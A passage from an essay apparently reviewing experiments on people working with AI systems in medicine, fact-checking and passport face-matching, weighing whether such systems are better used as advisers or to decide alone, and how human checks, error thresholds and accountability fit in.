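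*AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomized trial of reports on nerve and muscle tests, examined the opposite situation, in which the AI was worse than the doctors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI alone scored 0.70, while doctors scored 0.94 both with and without it. The doctors evidently disregarded the AI's bad output, and their scores were already so high that any good output could have raised them only slightly. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled the research on clinicians and language models and found that clinicians working with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, which seems right.

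### Advise or automate?

If a system performs better alone than with a person, the obvious answer is to let it decide alone, at least in cases where its performance has been measured. The fact-checking experiment is the best evidence for this because it directly tested dividing the work between people and the system, and found that this worked better. The face-matching results also support it. The meta-analyses offer weaker support. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average effect was positive but could easily be due to chance.

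Some airports already work like this. Carragher and Hancock describe electronic passport gates that let a traveller through if the face matches the passport closely enough and send everyone else to an officer.

Automation of this kind depends on predicting when the system is likely to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o on thousands of statements with known answers and tested it on statements from the same collection. An organisation whose cases change from month to month can't assume that new cases will resemble those used for calibration. It would have to keep checking a random sample of the automated decisions against the truth, which is possible for passports but harder for bail decisions.

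Vaccaro and colleagues argue that some errors in radiology and bail decisions are far worse than others, so keeping a person who prevents a few disastrous ones may be worthwhile even if average accuracy falls. The argument is sound, but the system's threshold can also account for how serious each type of error is. For example, European rules require passport gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of mismatched faces but allow them to reject up to 5% of genuine ones.

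Suppose 10,000 travellers arrive, 10 of them with someone else's passport, and the gate only just meets both limits. It will stop about 500 genuine travellers and practically all 10 impostors. If the officers then misjudge 15% of faces, a typical error rate for good photographs, they will let through one or two impostors, while the gate will let through almost none. The human check is therefore not necessarily the safer one. Officers are still needed to clear the genuine travellers the gate stopped, and they can also question people, which participants in photograph experiments cannot do.

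The argument from unfamiliar cases is that a system may fail absurdly on something new, and a person will notice. The evidence for this is discouraging. People protect themselves against a system that is often wrong. The doctors with the poor EMG system did no worse for using it, and neither did people matching faces with an aid that was right only 55% of the time, even when they had been told it was right on "most" trials. But people are much worse at catching the rare errors of a good system, which is presumably what the organisation wants them to do. The participants with the 90.5% reliable aid missed errors that nearly everyone catches without an aid, and the life-support operators who checked less as their aid kept succeeding had a similar problem.

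Still, none of these experiments presented a truly new kind of case. They were also far too small to measure the risk of very rare disasters, because an error that occurs once in 1,000 consultations would probably not occur in 260.

If the purpose of having a person is to catch such errors, it may be better to hide the system's verdict until the person has answered. Carragher and Hancock cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which a weighted average of independent human and machine judgements of faces was more accurate than either alone. But combining judgements by formula doesn't always add much. For the fact-checking task, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible combination of the AI's probability and the answers of people who had seen it would reach 75.3%, only slightly better than the 74.9% from splitting the cases.

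Accountability is a reason to keep a person responsible for decisions, however accurate the system is. A patient or a defendant may be entitled to a decision from someone who can explain it and answer for it. That person could sign each decision, or could set the thresholds and audit the results, which allows a good deal of automation. Where the law requires a human decision in every case, advice from a more accurate system usually helps. For the fact-checkers, a rough signal with three levels worked as well as an exact probability.
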